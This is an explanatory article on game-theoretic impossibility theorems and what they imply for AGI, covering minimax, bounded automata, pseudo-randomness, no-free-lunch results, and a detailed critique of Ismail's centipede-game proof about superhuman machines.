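# Theoretical limits on AI systems that can strategically outperform humans: what no-go theorems in game theory imply for AGI

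## Games, strategies and what a no-go theorem says

A no-go theorem, also called an impossibility theorem, is a proof that a list of assumptions cannot all hold together. There are several in the theory of computation and in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result also depends on what the others do. Some apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a general-purpose agent that can take on any game or task people give it, unlike a chess engine, which can only play chess. These theorems limit how much such a system could win, how well it could predict an opponent, or how far anyone could determine its behaviour in advance. The limits hold however capable the system is, provided that it and its opponents meet the assumptions, but a proof cannot show whether they would meet them in practice.

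### Games and their solutions

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes a game as a formal model of a situation in which several players make choices that affect one another. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player will do at every point where they might have to move, including points that never come up. A payoff is a number measuring how much a player likes an outcome for any reason, including unselfish reasons or ones unrelated to money. A rational player picks the action that leads to the outcome they most prefer, given what they expect the others to do.

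Matching pennies is about the smallest game with any strategy in it. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same moment. If the coins match, Even keeps both. If they differ, Odd does. Even's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

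The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A player who always makes the same choice can be exploited. If Even always shows heads, an Odd who notices will show tails and win every round. Players can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with stated probabilities. If Even shows heads with probability p and Odd shows heads with probability q, Even's expected payoff, the average over many rounds, is (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

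Suppose Even shows heads 60 percent of the time. Odd's best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against Even's, is to show tails every time, which earns Odd 0.2 pennies a round. If Even instead shows heads half the time, the first bracket in the formula is zero, so the expected payoff is zero whatever Odd does. If Odd also shows heads half the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each strategy is then a best response to the other, and game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

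Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof uses a procedure that adjusts any set of mixed strategies, one for each player. For each of a player's actions, the procedure calculates how much the player would gain by switching to that action outright, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to the probability of that action, then rescales the player's probabilities to sum to one. The procedure is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. That set must be an equilibrium. Among the actions each player is using, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If another action offered a positive gain, rescaling would reduce the probability of the first action, and the set would change.

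Existence is all the theorem gives. A game may have several equilibria, some worse than others for everybody, and Nash's proof does not pick among them. Even a single equilibrium can be a poor result, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The police hold two people for a serious crime and have no case unless one testifies against the other. Each prisoner can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by testifying. With Turocy and von Stengel's numbers:

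| | Other stays silent | Other testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent (cooperate)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Testify (defect)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other prisoner stays silent, testifying earns 3 and silence earns 2. If the other testifies, testifying earns 1 and silence earns 0. Testifying, or defecting, is better either way, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both stayed silent. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks from highest to lowest as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. The two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant (the totals are 4, 3, 3 and 2), so this is a general-sum game, in which both players can gain or both can lose.

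In both games the players choose at the same time. When players take turns and see each other's moves, the standard method is backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the start. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a service provider who chooses high or low quality and a customer who chooses whether to buy. If the customer buys, high quality gives each of them 2, while low quality gives the provider 3 and the customer 0. If the customer does not buy, the customer gets 1, and the provider gets 1 after preparing low quality or 0 after preparing high. If both choose at once, low quality gives the provider a higher payoff whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out and does not buy, so each gets 1.

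Now suppose the provider chooses first and the customer sees the choice. A customer who sees high quality buys, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1, and one who sees low quality walks away, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The provider therefore gets 2 from high quality and 1 from low quality, so it picks high quality and both do better than before. The payoffs for each outcome haven't changed, only who sees what before moving. Several of the theorems about machines depend on small changes of this kind.

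### What "superhuman" could mean

In chess, the word "superhuman" is easy to apply. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, notes that many top engines are now widely accepted as superhuman. White has an edge from moving first, so in a fair match each side plays white equally often. After enough games, the side with the higher score is the better player. Ismail guesses that 20 games might be enough for a human against an engine, with more needed in backgammon.

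In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so maximizing your own payoff is the same as maximizing your margin over your opponent. In a general-sum game, these aims can conflict. Suppose two players play a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One always defects, and the other cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The defector scores 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other ninety-nine, for a total of 102, while the copier scores 99. An unconditional defector can never score below its opponent in any round, but two copiers playing each other would have scored 200 each. The defector is therefore the stronger player if "superhuman" is defined only by the margin over the opponent, but the copiers are stronger if it is defined by the payoff earned.

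A second problem is that different players' payoffs may not be comparable, even though they look like scores. Payoffs represent a player's preferences, and Turocy and von Stengel compare them to degrees on a temperature scale, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged. So a 3 for one player is not obviously more than a 2 for the other. Comparing payoffs is harmless when they are sums of money. Otherwise it requires a separate assumption, and Nash, writing about cooperative games, thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that different players' payoffs are even comparable. Any theorem about one player outperforming another in a general-sum game therefore depends on a choice about how to handle this comparison.

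Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, argues that a "general" system should be superhuman in general-sum games too, where winning and losing have no clear definition. Considering only zero-sum games would avoid this difficulty, but Ismail's requirement seems right because much of what people would want from such a system is bargaining or joint work.

### How to read a no-go theorem

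A proof that four assumptions A, B, C and D contradict one another shows that at least one is false, but not which one. People may report the result as "D is impossible", particularly if D is the exciting assumption, but the proof equally supports "if D holds, then A, B or C fails". Both readings are open for Ismail's theorem, which shows that four assumptions about a superhuman machine and its human opponent conflict, although any three are consistent.

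Physicists have longer experience with no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, examined cases from the history of physics and concluded that a no-go theorem does not establish which of its elements to give up. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", extra facts that would fix the outcomes of measurements. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that the proof assumed what it set out to show, but few noticed. Jauch and Piron still called the result decisive in 1963. In 1966 John Bell showed that von Neumann's formal proof did not justify the informal conclusion, but in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim.

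The other case is more instructive because the proof was correct. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula showed, from five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Work on combining them largely stopped. Between 1971 and 1974 three separate groups combined them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the three was trying to get around the theorem, and their original papers did not cite it. They had used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had assumed but not listed among their conditions. Dardashti advises treating a no-go theorem, at first, as a guide to the ways one might still reach the goal.

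Dardashti, writing about physics, observes that mathematicians seldom disagree as much as physicists do about what their impossibility results imply. Theorems about games are secure as mathematics, but applying one to a machine that people might build is much more like physics, because somebody has to claim that real players match the ones in the proof. The unlisted assumptions deserve as much suspicion as the listed ones. A typical theorem in game theory tacitly assumes that the players' preferences stay fixed during play and that the list of available actions is complete. An AI system that persuades its opponent to want something else, or finds a move nobody had written down, is playing a different game from the one in the theorem, so it has not refuted the theorem.

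### Winning, predicting and being predicted

The theorems also differ in what they limit, and matching pennies can illustrate each kind. Some limit what an agent can win. Against an opponent who shows heads with probability one half, no agent, however intelligent, can win more than zero on average. Others limit what an agent can predict. If that opponent is tossing a fair coin, even the best player will call it correctly only half the time on average. The harder theorems of this kind deal with opponents who are also trying to predict the agent. A third group limits what others can predict about the agent. An example is the question of whether a computer program that plays the game forever will ever show tails. This is easy to answer for many programs, but the general question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

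People confuse these, usually by inferring "it will beat us" from "we cannot predict it". That inference fails for a coin, which wins nothing even though nobody can predict its next toss. The reverse inference fails too, because an Even who shows heads with probability exactly one half can publish that strategy, including the probabilities, and still cannot lose on average.

### A survey of impossibility results

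*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is the widest collection of such results for AI. It sorts them by which of five mechanisms produces the impossibility, and traces nearly all the results to a mismatch of size, such as between a finite amount of experience and the infinite number of theories that would fit it.

| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal reasoning cannot reach every truth | Rice's theorem: no algorithm decides, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program does |
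| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | A person's behaviour does not by itself reveal the person's preferences, since other preferences combined with other mistakes would look the same |
| Induction | Finite evidence fits many theories | "No free lunch": averaged evenly over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Several goals cannot all be met in full | Arrow's theorem: no voting rule for three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions |
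| Intractability | The answer exists but costs too much to find | Some classes of rules that a learner could find in principle take an infeasible amount of computing to learn |

The theorems about games fall into more than one category of this scheme. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the unpredictability of rational agents under induction, and paradoxes about players' beliefs about each other's beliefs under deduction. Their main table has no entry on how much one player can win from another.

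That table has a column recording whether each result has been proved, which is worth checking before citing the survey as a collection of proofs. The version published in 2023 has more than forty entries. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, is marked "no", as are Campbell's law, a similar claim about social indicators, and the thesis that no set of rules can capture ethics. The uncontrollability of AI is marked "yes" with the qualification "under degenerate conditions". For the unpredictability of superhuman AI, the note reads "definition of superhuman?", which is the same difficulty that arises with general-sum games. Two further entries, on whether people could explain or comprehend an advanced AI's decisions, are marked as unproven in the earlier version and as having an implicit sketch of a proof in the published one.

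The paper concludes only that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. A system without such a guarantee might still behave well nearly always, or it might not.

### Proofs, experiments and observations

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including machines that nobody has built yet. Experiments cannot do that, but they can test whether a given set of players meets an assumption. The prisoner's dilemma originated in such a test. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs a hundred times. Backward induction predicts that both players will defect in every round. In the last round, neither has any future play to consider, so both defect. Cooperating in round ninety-nine therefore cannot change what happens in round one hundred, so both defect there too, and the same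 reasoning applies back to the first round. The colleagues did not play that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have taken the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

Nash, who commented on a draft, disagreed, because cooperating over a hundred rounds does not show that it would be irrational to defect in a single one, and people would not be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. The experiment did not refute the theorem, because the two players did not meet one of its assumptions. It revealed something about those players, but left open how a player who could complete that reasoning would behave, and whether following it would be wise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether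 the theory predicts what people do.

Researchers who observe systems in ordinary use don't set the payoffs, as they would in an experiment, and often don't know what information the system had when it acted. They can, however, find behaviour that no experimenter thought to test for, and a single well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. Such a case can't establish how often the same thing would happen with other payoffs or in a system trained differently.

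## Proofs about zero-sum games: how much a stronger player can win

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a limit on what a player can expect to win from a careful opponent, however unequal their abilities. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) recounts that James Waldegrave had already described a solution of this kind for a two-person card game, but few people noticed. Later theorems deal with players who fall short of von Neumann's ideal because they lack enough memory, random numbers, or information about the game or the opponent. These theorems all bear on whether one program could be best against every opponent.

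### The minimax theorem

Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies for a dollar a round, and Even has to announce heads or tails before Odd chooses. Odd picks the other side, so Even loses a dollar. If Odd has to announce first, Even wins a dollar. If the players announce probabilities instead of sides, whoever goes first can announce a fair coin and break even on average, so going first is no longer a disadvantage.

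Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that mixed strategies close this gap in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses y. Then:

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x and makes the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to when the first knows y. Their common value is called the value of the game.

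*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) starts with the easy half of the proof. For any x and y, x's worst result is at most u(x, y), and the best reply to y earns at least u(x, y). So the payoff that the player choosing x can guarantee is no higher than the payoff that the player choosing y can hold them to. The opposite inequality is harder to prove, and it can fail if players can't randomise, as the announced coins showed.

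*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) gives a short proof of the minimax theorem from Nash's theorem that an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium (x*, y*) gives the first player some payoff v. Because y* is a best response to x*, no reply to x* can push the first player below v, so the left side is at least v. Because x* is a best response to y*, the first player can't get more than v against y*, so the right side is at most v. The left side cannot exceed the right, so both equal v. Von Neumann proved his theorem more than two decades before Nash proved his, so he had to use a different argument. George Dantzig later derived the result from linear programming, a standard method of optimising under linear constraints. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) notes that this also makes the value quick to compute, at least once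 the table of payoffs is written out.

Matching pennies has a value of zero, and a player can guarantee that average result by flipping a fair coin. A player who shows heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.20 dollars a round to an opponent who knows it, or 20 dollars over a hundred rounds. But luck alone will often put one of two perfect players 10 dollars ahead after a hundred rounds, so a short match is weak evidence about who is better.

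A program that is unbeatable on average may therefore still win less from a particular opponent than another program would. The fair coin also wins nothing on average from the 60 percent player, whereas showing the right side every time wins 0.20 a round. The strategy that wins the most from one opponent can usually be beaten by another. If the two players play each role equally often, any advantage of one role cancels out, and no program can average more than zero against someone who plays the minimax strategy in both roles.

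### Chess, Go and games with three players

The theorem also applies to chess and Go. Because both players see every move, backward induction shows that a safe strategy exists without randomising. Most adults know one for tic-tac-toe, so no machine can beat them at it. Nobody knows one for chess, or even whether perfect play leads to a draw, because backward induction would require working through an astronomical number of positions. People can lose to chess and Go programs without contradicting von Neumann's theorem, because a safe strategy exists but they can't find it. The programs don't have one either, and win by making fewer serious mistakes than their opponents.

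In practice, the theorem's guarantee helps a player only if they can find and carry out the safe strategy. A player can do this in matching pennies, but most contests that people would care about losing to a machine are probably more like chess, where the safe strategy is unknown.

With three players, the guarantee can fail. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three toss fair coins, everyone's expected payoff is zero. But two of them could secretly toss one coin and both show the result. The third player then differs from them half the time and loses a dollar a round on average, whatever strategy they use. If the two opponents randomise separately, the best they can do is hold the third player to zero. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, distinguishes what a player in a many-player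 game can guarantee from what the others can hold that player to by randomising independently. The two amounts are always equal in two-player games. In this three-player game they are −1 and 0, so a person could play perfectly and still lose on average to two copies of one program that share a random seed.

### Players with limited memory

A minimax strategy for repeated matching pennies needs a fresh random choice every round. A player that can't randomize each round has to repeat an old pattern or follow a rule, which a bigger machine might learn. Ben-Porath asked how much bigger the machine would have to be.

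In this model, each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's action. For example, an automaton with two states can copy the opponent's previous move in the prisoner's dilemma. The players choose their automata in advance, possibly at random, and the machines then play forever. The payoff is the long-run average per round. Abraham Neyman had already used such machines to show that players with bounded memory can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where backward induction leads to defection in every round.

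Ben-Porath proved that if the weaker automaton has n states and the stronger one has polynomially many, such as n¹⁰, the stronger player's advantage vanishes as n grows, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round. The same is true of any size whose logarithm grows more slowly than n. The weaker player's defence is to draw n actions at random from the minimax mixture, build them into the automaton as a list, and play through the list repeatedly, regardless of what the opponent does. The stronger automaton's state at the start of each pass is all it retains from earlier passes. From any one starting state, the chance of doing noticeably better than the value shrinks exponentially as n grows. Unless the stronger automaton has exponentially many states, there is almost certainly no starting state from which it can do noticeably better than the value.

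An automaton with about exp(c·n·ln n) states, for some constant c, can exploit an n-state opponent completely, as if it saw each of the opponent's moves before replying. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes the method as "guess-and-check". The stronger automaton guesses that its opponent is the first on a list of all n-state automata and plays the perfect reply. If it loses a round, the guess was wrong, and it moves on to the next automaton on the list. The losses eventually stop because the list is finite.

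A much shorter list is enough for matching pennies, which Makarov calls odds and evens, because a player who doesn't intend to lose only has to know what the opponent does after losing. Makarov counts 17,496 three-state automata but at most 68 different patterns of play after losing. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that the threshold for complete exploitation in this game is near 2ⁿ states. In general, it is near the nth power of the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer.

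| States in the stronger automaton | Result in matching pennies when n is large |
|---|---|
| Any number that grows more slowly than exponentially | It gains almost nothing per round (Ben-Porath) |
| About 1.999ⁿ | It wins close to a dollar a round, but not quite (Neyman and Spencer) |
| 2ⁿ times a polynomial | A single automaton wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent (Makarov) |

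How much an automaton of some intermediate size could win, such as 1.5ⁿ, was still an open problem when Neyman and Spencer wrote.

Counting a computer's states makes an exponential advantage look harder to achieve than it is, because a memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. The stronger player needs roughly enough memory to write down the weaker player's list of n coin tosses. Someone who cycles through a thousand prepared tosses is fairly safe from an opponent who can remember only a few dozen bits, but an opponent with pencil and paper could record one full pass and win every round after that. Against a real computer, the defence works only if the list is about as long as the match, which amounts to tossing a new coin every round.

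### Limited randomness and pseudo-random numbers

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) calculated in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that a player who lacks a fraction γ of the random coin tosses needed for a match can lose γ dollars a round. For example, a player with only 80 tosses for a hundred-round match can lose $0.20 a round, as much as a player who shows heads 60 percent of the time.

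To win that much, the opponent lists all 2⁸⁰ sequences of moves that the 80 tosses could produce. Each round, the opponent bets on the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the actual move. If most of the remaining sequences have the same next move, the opponent will probably win the round. If they are evenly split, the opponent has only an even chance of winning, but the round eliminates half of them, which yields one bit of information. Budinich and Fortnow proved that expected winnings and information together come to at least one unit per round, or 100 units over 100 rounds. At most 80 of those units can be information, because there are only 80 bits to learn, so the opponent's expected winnings are at least $20.

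But 2⁸⁰ is more than a million billion billion, and no opponent can go through a list that long. Cryptographic pseudo-random generators use this limit to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell apart from real coin tosses, except with negligible probability. (A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial.) Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography relies on them. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if one-way functions exist, a seed far shorter than the match is enough for an approximate equilibrium between players limited to feasible computations.

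Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, studied repeated two-person zero-sum games in which equilibrium requires randomising. They showed that if one-way functions do not exist, an opponent with feasible computing power could gradually reconstruct a player's short random seed and win more than the game's value. They proved only that this gain would be more than negligible, whereas an opponent with unlimited computing power could gain an amount proportional to the missing randomness.

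A person therefore doesn't need to be clever to play matching pennies against a superhuman machine. People are bad at improvising random sequences, but a phone could choose the moves using a secure pseudorandom generator and a secret seed. This would limit any computationally feasible opponent's expected winnings to almost zero. To win more, the machine would have to break the generator or go outside the game and steal the seed.

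### No free lunch, and an exception

In all of these results, the players know the payoffs. A general-purpose agent would also face problems it could learn about only by trial. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. It proves that any two such algorithms that never repeat an input do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible functions.

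For example, suppose each of three closed boxes is either empty or holds a prize, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Whatever the searcher finds in the first box, each of the other two holds a prize in two of the four remaining arrangements. The first box therefore gives no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next box can beat any other.

If the even average described the real world, learning would be pointless. Researchers often choose among learning algorithms by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that on the even average, keeping the worst one works just as well. Wolpert considers the theorems important for what they show about uneven distributions of problems, and as a warning about claims for an algorithm that don't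 specify which problems it will face.

Real problems are surely not spread evenly over all conceivable problems. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* works out the exact conditions under which the no-free-lunch result holds for uneven distributions and concludes that there is no reason to expect them in practice. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives more weight to functions that a short program can describe. Some algorithms then do better than others on average, although the paper finds only a "somewhat limited" advantage. The original theorem rules out a learner that is best when all conceivable problems count equally, which is a very weak restriction on a machine that only has to deal with this world.

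The no-free-lunch theorem can fail in competitive settings even when all problems are weighted equally. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready studied self-play, in which a program trains against itself or its variants to produce a champion that then faces an outside opponent. They judged the champion by its worst-case payoff, which it receives when the opponent finds the most damaging reply.

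In the smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either ½ or 1. Suppose that in training, one reply to move 1 gave ½ and one reply to move 2 gave 1. The worst case for move 1 must then be ½, while the worst case for move 2 depends on the untried reply and averages ¾. Averaged over all the games consistent with the training, a method that picks move 2 therefore does better by ¼ than one that picks move 1. This advantage is the same if the opponent knows only some of the payoffs. Once a bad reply to a move has been found, there is no point in exploring that move further unless every alternative is as bad.

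Some ways of training a champion can thus be better than others, without any assumption about which games are likely. However, this depends on the goal. Lehre and Lin's 2024 paper, *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, considers the goal of finding a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, in zero-sum games that have exactly one such equilibrium. Judged by the number of payoffs they had to look up, all algorithms again did equally well on average over all such games of a given size. Neither result produces a program that is best against every opponent. The better-trained champion is better only on average over games, and only when judged by its performance against the opponent it does worst against.

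### Programs that can read each other's code

Klimenko and Klimenko (2020) addressed the claim more directly in *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments*. They considered learning algorithms with unlimited computing power that produce a playing program, which must then compete within strict limits. Some games have a program that beats or draws with all others, and a good learner only has to find it. In other games, which are "strongly intransitive", every program loses to some other program, as rock loses to paper. Cycles also occur in games whose rules don't require them. In a 2021 ranking of chess engines, Stockfish came out ahead of Fat Fritz, Fat Fritz ahead of Houdini, and Houdini ahead of Stockfish.

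Klimenko and Klimenko proved that when two learning algorithms receive each other's source code before producing their programs, no algorithm can defeat every opponent in a strongly intransitive game. A universal winner would have to finish and produce a program whatever opponent it faced. An opponent could therefore run the winner's code, see which program it produces, and submit one that beats that program.

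They extended the result to all games, including those with a dominant program, by letting a learner refuse to finish. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Some opponent may therefore run forever without the supposed winner being able to prove it, so that opponent never loses. This second theorem seems much less relevant to real contests, which have deadlines, because an opponent that misses the deadline forfeits.

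The first theorem is more robust, but it rules out less than it may seem to. It concerns programs that don't randomise. Klimenko and Klimenko acknowledge that a learner with a random generator could play an equilibrium mixture, though this falls far short of winning every game that somebody could win. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option with equal probability earns an average of zero against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. The opponent in the proof also needs the winner's complete code and enough computing power to run its entire learning process. A person facing an advanced machine would probably have neither. Klimenko and Klimenko make an exception for algorithms with more information or resources than their rivals, which may well include the machines people are most concerned about.

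## Ismail's proof that four assumptions about a superhuman machine conflict

The minimax theorem limits what a machine can win when one player's gain is the other's loss. In most dealings between people, both sides can gain, and Ismail wanted a limit that covers those too. Ismail's theorem covers two-person games in which the players take turns and see every earlier move. It assumes that the human player knows the machine's strategy, always picks the reply with the highest payoff, and is free to depart from whatever the machine predicts. Under these assumptions, the machine cannot be superhuman across all such games. One game in which the machine fails is enough to prove this, and Ismail uses the centipede game.

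Ismail circulated the first version of the paper in September 2022, followed by a preprint with fuller definitions in November 2023 and the journal version in 2024. This account follows the 2023 preprint except where it names another version. Small changes in the definitions matter a great deal, so the objections below apply to the journal version only as far as it keeps the preprint's wording.

### The four assumptions

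Three assumptions are about the human and one is about the machine.

- Access to Machine's Strategy, or Access for short: at every point in every game, the human knows the machine's strategy and can take it as fixed. Ismail likens this to using a chess engine during a game. In the 2022 version the human may read and copy the machine's source code but not change it. In 2024 Ismail renamed the assumption "Machine Strategy".
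- Rationality: in every game, the human plays a best response to the machine's strategy.
- Strategic Unpredictability: whatever strategy the machine predicts for the human, the human is free to choose a different one. The 2022 version has "Freedom of the Mind" instead, which rules out a machine that digitally clones the human's brain.
- Superhuman Machine: the machine is superhuman in a sense that takes some defining.

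The players meet in pairs of games and swap roles between the two. One player outperforms the other if their expected payoff over the whole contest is higher, however many times they repeat the pair. A machine is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

1. It outperforms the human in at least one game.
2. The human does not outperform it in any game.
3. In every game, there is some human strategy against which the machine would earn at least the average payoff that people get when they play the game among themselves.

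The last condition excludes machines that stay ahead by leaving both players badly off, such as one that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Ismail calculates the human average by pooling the payoffs of both roles from published experiments. In 2022 the condition was instead that experts should not judge the machine's strategy below average, and Ismail conceded that any such definition has a subjective element. This difficulty is common in general-sum games. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) restrict *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* to zero-sum games because they can define help and harm precisely there.

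### The centipede game

Two players take turns, and at each turn the player whose move it is either stops the game or continues. The game has an even number of moves, m. If player 1 stops at their k-th turn, player 1 gets 2k and player 2 gets 2k − 1. If player 2 stops at their k-th turn, player 1 gets 2k − 1 and player 2 gets 2k + 2. If nobody ever stops, they get m + 2 and m + 1. With six moves:

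| Game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Player 1 stops at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Player 2 stops at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

The total grows with every move, but a player who continues loses a point if the other then stops. At move 6, player 2 gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so player 2 stops. Player 1 can foresee this at move 5 and stops there, because stopping gives player 1 6 points and continuing gives 5. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so player 1 stops at once and the players get 2 and 1. They would have had 8 and 7 if neither had stopped. People mostly don't play this way. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments and found frequent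 cooperation except under extreme conditions.

### The proof

Ismail assumes that all four assumptions hold and derives a contradiction from a centipede game of at least six moves.

Suppose the machine follows backward induction and stops whenever it can. As player 1 it gets 2, which is less than people typically get, so it fails the average condition. Stopping at the first move with high probability is no good either. If that probability is above 0.75, the machine gets 2 at least three quarters of the time and at best m + 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff below

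0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (m + 2) = 2 + 0.25m.

A lemma shows that the human average is above 0.8m − 0.5. This is the larger number when m is at least 6, so a superhuman machine must continue at the first move with probability at least 0.25.

The human knows the machine's strategy (Access) and best-responds to it with a strategy that doesn't randomise (Rationality). Ismail uses Strategic Unpredictability to conclude that the machine is not best-responding to the human. If both players were best-responding, the game would end at the first move, which was ruled out earlier in the proof. Whoever stops the game gets more than the other player. Ismail concludes that the best-responding human comes out ahead in both roles, so the human outperforms the machine and the machine is not superhuman.

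This last step is correct for a machine that continues at the first move and never randomises. Suppose that in the six-move game the machine plans to stop at move 5 as player 1 and at move 6 as player 2. The human stops one move earlier each time and gets 6 points to the machine's 3 in the first game and 6 to 5 in the second. If the machine never stops, the human wins 8 to 5 and 8 to 7. The human wins the pair by 4 points in either case, and the same is true for any other plan of this kind. But the step fails for mixed strategies, which the definitions allow.

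### The human average

The lemma about the human average contains a slip. According to Ismail, the review by Krockow and colleagues gives the lowest average stopping point in centipede games of this type as 0.4 of the game's length, so people stop, on average, no earlier than move 0.4m. The lemma uses payoffs of 0.8m and 0.8m − 1 for that point. Those are the payoffs at player 1's own turn number 0.4m, which comes about twice as late in the game because the players alternate.

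The two payoffs at move n average n + 0.5, whoever stops there. For example, the payoffs at move 4 in the table above are 3 and 6, which average 4.5. The lower bound on the human average should therefore be about 0.4m + 0.5. For a ten-move game this is 4.5, whereas the lemma's bound is 7.5.

A longer game fixes this problem. The machine's maximum of 2 + 0.25m is below 0.4m + 0.5 when m exceeds 10, so a twelve-move centipede game gives the result the preprint claims for a six-move one. This assumes that people get through at least the same proportion of the longer game, which seems safe enough because experimental subjects tend to stop later when there are more moves.

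The proof compares the machine's payoff as player 1 with an average pooled over both roles, but it is less clear how such a comparison should be made. If the definition required a machine to reach the pooled average as player 1 in every game, no machine or person could meet it. For example, if player 1 gets between 0 and 1 and player 2 always gets 9, the pooled average is between 4.5 and 5, which player 1 cannot reach. A workable definition has to average the machine's payoffs over both roles as well.

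A machine could therefore escape the contradiction by stopping at once as player 1 and never stopping as player 2. In the six-move game, the machine gets 2 as player 1 and the human gets 1. When the machine is player 2, a best-responding human also continues to the end, so the machine gets 7 and the human gets 8. Each side totals 9, so neither outperforms the other, and the machine's average of 4.5 is well above the corrected lower bound of 2.9. Making the game longer rules out this strategy only if people on average continue past the halfway point. They may well do so, but the proof would then need a stronger finding about people than the one it cites.

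### Some winning strategy, or the best reply

By the 2023 definition, the human outperforms the machine if some strategy would give the human the higher payoff, even if the human doesn't use it. In the centipede game, stopping at the first opportunity in both roles is such a strategy, provided the machine sometimes continues at the first move. If the machine always continues there, the human earns 2 + 4 = 6 and the machine earns 1 + 1 = 2. If it continues with probability c, the human finishes 4c ahead.

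The result then stands, but the proof doesn't need most of the assumptions. A player can stop a game at the first chance without reading the machine's strategy, being rational or being hard to predict. Conditions 2 and 3 in the definition of "superhuman" already contradict each other if the average applies to player 1 alone, as in the proof. Stopping at the first chance is also an odd way to beat a machine, because the players share 8 points over the two games when they could have shared 30 by continuing to the end.

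The 2022 version compares the payoffs from the strategies that the two players actually use, and the 2023 proof does the same, since the human in it chooses a best response. On this reading, the proof needs the Access and Rationality assumptions. But a machine that randomises can still get a higher payoff than the human, as the table for the six-move game shows.

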